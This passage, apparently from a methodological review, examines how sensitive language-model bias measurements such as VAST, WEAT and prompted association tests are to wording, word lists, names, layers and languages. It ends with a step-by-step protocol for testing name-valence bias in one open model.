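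There is fairly good evidence that VAST scores in GPT-2 hold across different wordings. At layer 8, three kinds of sentence gave almost the same score with all three lexica. Wording mattered more for the RPAM score that Hodel and colleagues report for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which fell from .71 to .56 when the template changed. Wolfe and Caliskan used only "This is WORD" in their bias tests, so their paper doesn't show whether the bias results depend on wording.

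### Prompted association tests on chat models

Researchers now often test chat models by giving them a version of the IAT as a written task. In the LLM Word Association Test (Bai et al., 2025), the tester supplies two names or group labels and a list of words, and the model writes one of the two beside each word. In their abstract (reprinted in Lewis, *Mixed Impressions*, 2025), Bai and colleagues describe the method as a way to test proprietary models whose embeddings are not accessible.

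Bai and colleagues found that models which pass explicit tests of bias can still produce biased associations. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues' scores correlate strongly with embedding-based measures and predict the models' decisions. These results are encouraging for tests like WEAT, but a forced choice can exaggerate a weak preference. A model that slightly favours one label for every pleasant word may produce the same list as one that strongly favours it.

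Not every model shows a bias in such tests. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) adapted a psychological test, analysed individual trials, and found structured differences in some models but not others. They treat the null results as informative, but warn that uniform or neutral-looking answers do not prove that a model is unbiased.

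Prompted tests don't require choosing a layer or a geometric correction, but they have their own sources of instability, and wording matters at least as much as it does in tests on embeddings. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) examined how prompts affect bias scores and task performance, and concluded that evaluations need to use varied prompts. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting a model reason before it answers reduces some implicit bias, so a tester has to state whether reasoning was on.

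### Changing the word lists

Every association test also depends on the words chosen to represent its concepts. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 of these word lists from 18 highly cited papers in *Bad Seeds*. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research on bias, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear.

In one study, researchers tested how much the choice of word list matters by training static embeddings on book reviews and measuring how close six published lists of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave consistent results in reviews of romances, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography. Someone comparing the two genres could therefore reach different conclusions about which portrays women more negatively, depending on the list.

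The example slightly overstates the problem, because the lists do not all represent the same concept. Some contain words such as "sister" and "daughter", while one includes "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". Lists of stereotyped jobs and family terms can give different results even if the measurement works perfectly.

The polar words can also distort results. Antoniak and Mimno point out that "cancer", which is on WEAT's unpleasant list, may be more common in text about some groups than others. An old-fashioned first name might lie near "cancer" only because older people get the disease more often. "Jail" and "poverty" carry a similar risk in tests of race. Dropping one polar word at a time would show whether an effect depends on a few of them.

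Replacing a whole polar list can affect results much more. In BERT, the correlation between how common a minority name is and its measured pleasantness was .49 with the 25-word lists and −.02 with the eight-word lists, as described in the section on split names.

Another of Antoniak and Mimno's warnings does not apply to VAST. Some methods find a bias direction by pairing the words of two lists, such as "man" with "woman", and running a principal component analysis on the pairs. Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling which words were paired changed the result considerably, including for pleasant and unpleasant words. VAST uses SC-WEAT, which averages over each list separately, so the order of the words makes no difference.

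Their experiments used static embeddings trained on collections of 7 million to 99 million words, far smaller than a language model's training data. They expect the problem to extend to contextual embeddings but did not test this. Larger training sets should reduce the noise in rare words, but they would not stop "cancer" from appearing more often in text about older people.

### How much depends on the names

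Tests 3 and 4 in the standard set provide a small check on whether results depend on the choice of names, because they compare the same two groups using different name lists and the same kind of pleasant and unpleasant words. In 2017, the two effect sizes nearly matched in GloVe but were .58 and 1.24 in word2vec. That gap is about two standard errors, so chance in the choice of names may not explain all of it.

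Using only a few dozen names leaves a lot of uncertainty, even without other problems. If the names are a random sample from a larger pool, a WEAT effect of .5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .05 to .95 with 32 names in each group, and about −.15 to 1.15 with 16. Adding sentences barely narrows these intervals.

Selvam and colleagues found a similar problem when they reran the bagel test 100 times for each model, each time with a random tenth of its occupation list. The scores of three of the models overlapped so much that their ranking depended on which occupations were in the sample. The scores still overlapped when the samples included a quarter or half of the list.

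Results depend on the balance of the test items as well as on which items are used. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a RoBERTa classifier to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They measured the gap between women and men in precision (for example, the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses). On the original test set, this gap had a correlation of .71 with the percentage of women in each occupation. After they removed biographies from the test set so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the same classifier produced a correlation of −.89.

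Precision depends on how common an occupation is in each group, which is probably why it is so sensitive. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of nurses and wrongly labels 5% of other people as nurses, whatever their sex. If 100 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses, precision is 67% for women and 15% for men. The gap in the share of each occupation's real members that the classifier recognised hardly changed, with correlations of .78 and .75.

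Orgad and Belinkov recommend treating the dataset and the measure as separate choices, because researchers usually take both from the same earlier paper. In a name test, the equivalent precaution is to apply more than one measure to the same matched groups of names.

### Other models

Wolfe and Caliskan focused on GPT-2 but also ran VAST on GPT-Neo, GPT-J, XLNet, BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and mT5, a multilingual version of T5. Removing dominant components improved the score in every next-word prediction model they tested. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues describe GPT-Neo as the model that encoded human valence most strongly in that comparison, so the finding that language models represent the pleasantness of ordinary words is not limited to GPT-2. They also report that human dominance ratings correlated moderately with the vectors, while arousal ratings correlated with them at below .30.

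The best layer differed between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. It was layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2, two-thirds of the way up, but layer 12 of 32 in GPT-Neo, just over a third of the way up.

Newer models differ even more. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* derived emotion vectors from two open models and correlated their main direction of variation with human valence ratings. In Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation reached about .8 at layers 13 to 16 and collapsed around layer 18. In Apertus 8B, it was close to zero for the first half of the model and did not pass .60 until layer 21. A tester who used Gemma's best layer on Apertus would find almost no correlation, though valence may still be present in the early layers of Apertus along a weaker direction.

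Other results suggest that avoiding the very last layers matters more than finding the best one. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested ten models on 58 word properties and found that the final layer was never the best predictor. In the five models that generate text, less than 1% of the best layers fell in the last fifth of the model. But when words appeared in sentences, most models kept 80–90% of their peak performance through much of their depth. Many of the bias tests described earlier, including VAST's own, used the final layer.

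Wolfe and Caliskan reported their bias tests only for GPT-2, so VAST provides no direct evidence on whether its correction changes measured bias in the same way in GPT-Neo or BERT. Other studies give little reason to assume it does. Half of the 70 results by Ono and colleagues changed significance or moved by more than .5 after whitening, and only two of the twelve pairs that Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues tested had the same sign in all five models.

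A difference between models is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation within each model. If rewording a neutral sentence changes each model's effect size by .4, a gap of .3 between two models tested on one sentence each is weak evidence that the models differ.

### Other languages

The correction improved mT5's VAST scores in seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. All but French also appear in the ValNorm study of static embeddings, which included German instead. Wolfe and Caliskan's bias tests covered only English.

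A model that represents valence well in English may represent it poorly in another language. *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (2025) trained classifiers to tell positive words from negative ones using the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Accuracy was nearly perfect in English from layer 10 onward and above .85 in the middle and later layers in Chinese. In Dutch it stayed below .75, and with a bilingual prompt it fell to about .54 in the deepest layer, which is little better than guessing if the two classes are equally common.

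The same model's vectors gave nearly perfect accuracy on another task in all three languages, so the problem in Dutch seems specific to valence. Any bias result from the Dutch vectors would be hard to trust, and an English VAST score would not reveal the problem. The check has to use ratings from speakers of the language being tested.

Even with good vectors, a translated bias test may not measure the same thing as the original. The contrast between European-American and African-American names has no direct equivalent in Turkish or Polish, so the tester has to choose groups that matter where the language is spoken and names that people there recognise as typical of those groups. A different result could come from different attitudes, the change of groups or a poor translation.

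Grammar can change what researchers count as bias. Delobelle and colleagues describe a Dutch study that measured bias as the model's general preference for male pronouns. It did not count an association between an occupation and a gendered pronoun, because the language leads one to expect it. The score by Kurita and colleagues removes the general preference and keeps the association, so the two approaches could give contradictory results for the same Dutch model even if neither contains an error.

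### Variation as part of the result

One reply is that this variation is not a flaw, because a language model gives a word different vectors in different sentences, so there may be no single association between a name and pleasantness to measure. On this view, a tester should report the whole distribution, as CEAT does by sampling thousands of sets of sentences. Selvam and colleagues likewise suggest that benchmarks come with a measure of uncertainty instead of a single number.

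This reply is convincing for natural sentences, where an average can hide real differences. But unlike a random sample of Reddit comments, ten templates that a researcher made up don't represent any particular population of sentences, so the share of them with a positive effect has no obvious meaning outside the test. That share is still useful as a warning when it is far below 100%.

The reply also doesn't cover every kind of variation. An effect that appears after removing eight components but not five reflects the tester's method, because the model did the same thing both times. The same is true of an effect that depends on whether the tester averages the pieces of a name or uses the last piece. Mixing these choices with differences between sentences would produce a wide distribution that nobody could interpret, so a tester should report them separately.

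Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Position*, relate the problem to psychology, where researchers have long dealt with measures of bias that disagree. They propose a framework, EcoLevels, for choosing bias tests, reconciling conflicting results and predicting where a bias will generalise. It classifies tests by ecological validity (how closely they resemble real use) and by level of abstraction. A WEAT on "This is Jamal" is abstract and very unlike real use, while a request for a job reference is concrete and realistic. If the two disagree, researchers using EcoLevels would ask what each one measures before deciding that either is wrong.

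Morehouse and colleagues also draw five lessons from the social sciences:

1. Understand the intended construct, meaning the concept that the test is supposed to measure, and test that.
2. Translate human constructs before applying them to models.
3. Use conflicting results to refine theories.
4. Design "no-lose" experiments, which are informative whichever way they turn out.
5. Be specific, because specific tests make effects visible.

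Research on people supports the last lesson. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, cites a study in which implicit attitudes to Afrocentric hair texture were stronger predictors than general anti-Black attitudes. A general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant words may miss a bias that appears only in a narrower context, such as descriptions of competence at work.

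The lesson about translation is especially relevant to VAST, which shares the IAT's word lists but may not measure the same construct. The framework is a good guide to choosing and interpreting tests, but it does not specify how many sentences or names a tester needs.

### A protocol for testing one model

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an open model places European-American names nearer to pleasant words than it places African-American names. The repetition counts below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

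1. **Fix the method on ordinary words.** Remove the polar words from the valence lexicon and split the rest in half. Use one half to choose the layer, the geometric correction and the rule for split words, and report the VAST score on the other half. Don't change these choices after seeing the results for names.
2. **Vary the sentence.** Write 20 neutral templates that differ in tense and wording. For a model like GPT-2, put the name last. Also collect about 50 natural sentences for each name, the number after which Tikhomirova and Wulff saw diminishing returns. Report the two kinds of sentence separately.
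3. **Run the controls.** In every template, repeat the tests on flowers and weapons and compute the VAST score. Report any template that fails, along with its race effect.
4. **Vary the words.** Match the groups of names on frequency and number of pieces. Then resample the names and the polar words 1,000 times, first separately and then together. Repeat the test with a second list of names and a second list of polar words.
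5. **Vary the model and the method.** Use the same names and templates on two sizes of one model family and on two other families. Choose the layer afresh for each model. Show the bias results without the correction, and with a slightly weaker and a slightly stronger one.
6. **Report the spread.** For each source of variation, give the median effect, the range that contains 95% of the results, and the share of results with the same sign. Add the average association of each group with each polar list, as *ML-EAT* (2024) does. Don't treat the 1,000 resamples as 1,000 independent experiments to get a tiny *p*-value.

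For a test in another language, native speakers should choose the groups and check the words, and step 1 needs ratings from speakers of that language.

The templates require little computation. The 64 names in test 3, 50 polar words, 100 control words and 399 lexicon words total at most 613 words, or 12,260 short sentences for each model. Resampling reuses the stored vectors, so it needs no further model runs.

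Suppose the VAST score is between .82 and .85 in all 20 templates, and every template passes both controls. Suppose also that the race effect is positive in all 20, with a median of .35 and a standard deviation of .12 across templates. A tester who varied only the wording might call this a robust bias.

But suppose resampling the names gives a standard deviation of .24. The 95% range for names is then about −.12 to .82. If the two sources of variation are independent, names account for 80% of the combined variance and wording for 20%. The tester can report that these names show a consistent difference in neutral sentences, but not that the difference extends to other names from the same groups. Testing that would require more names, and adding templates would not help.
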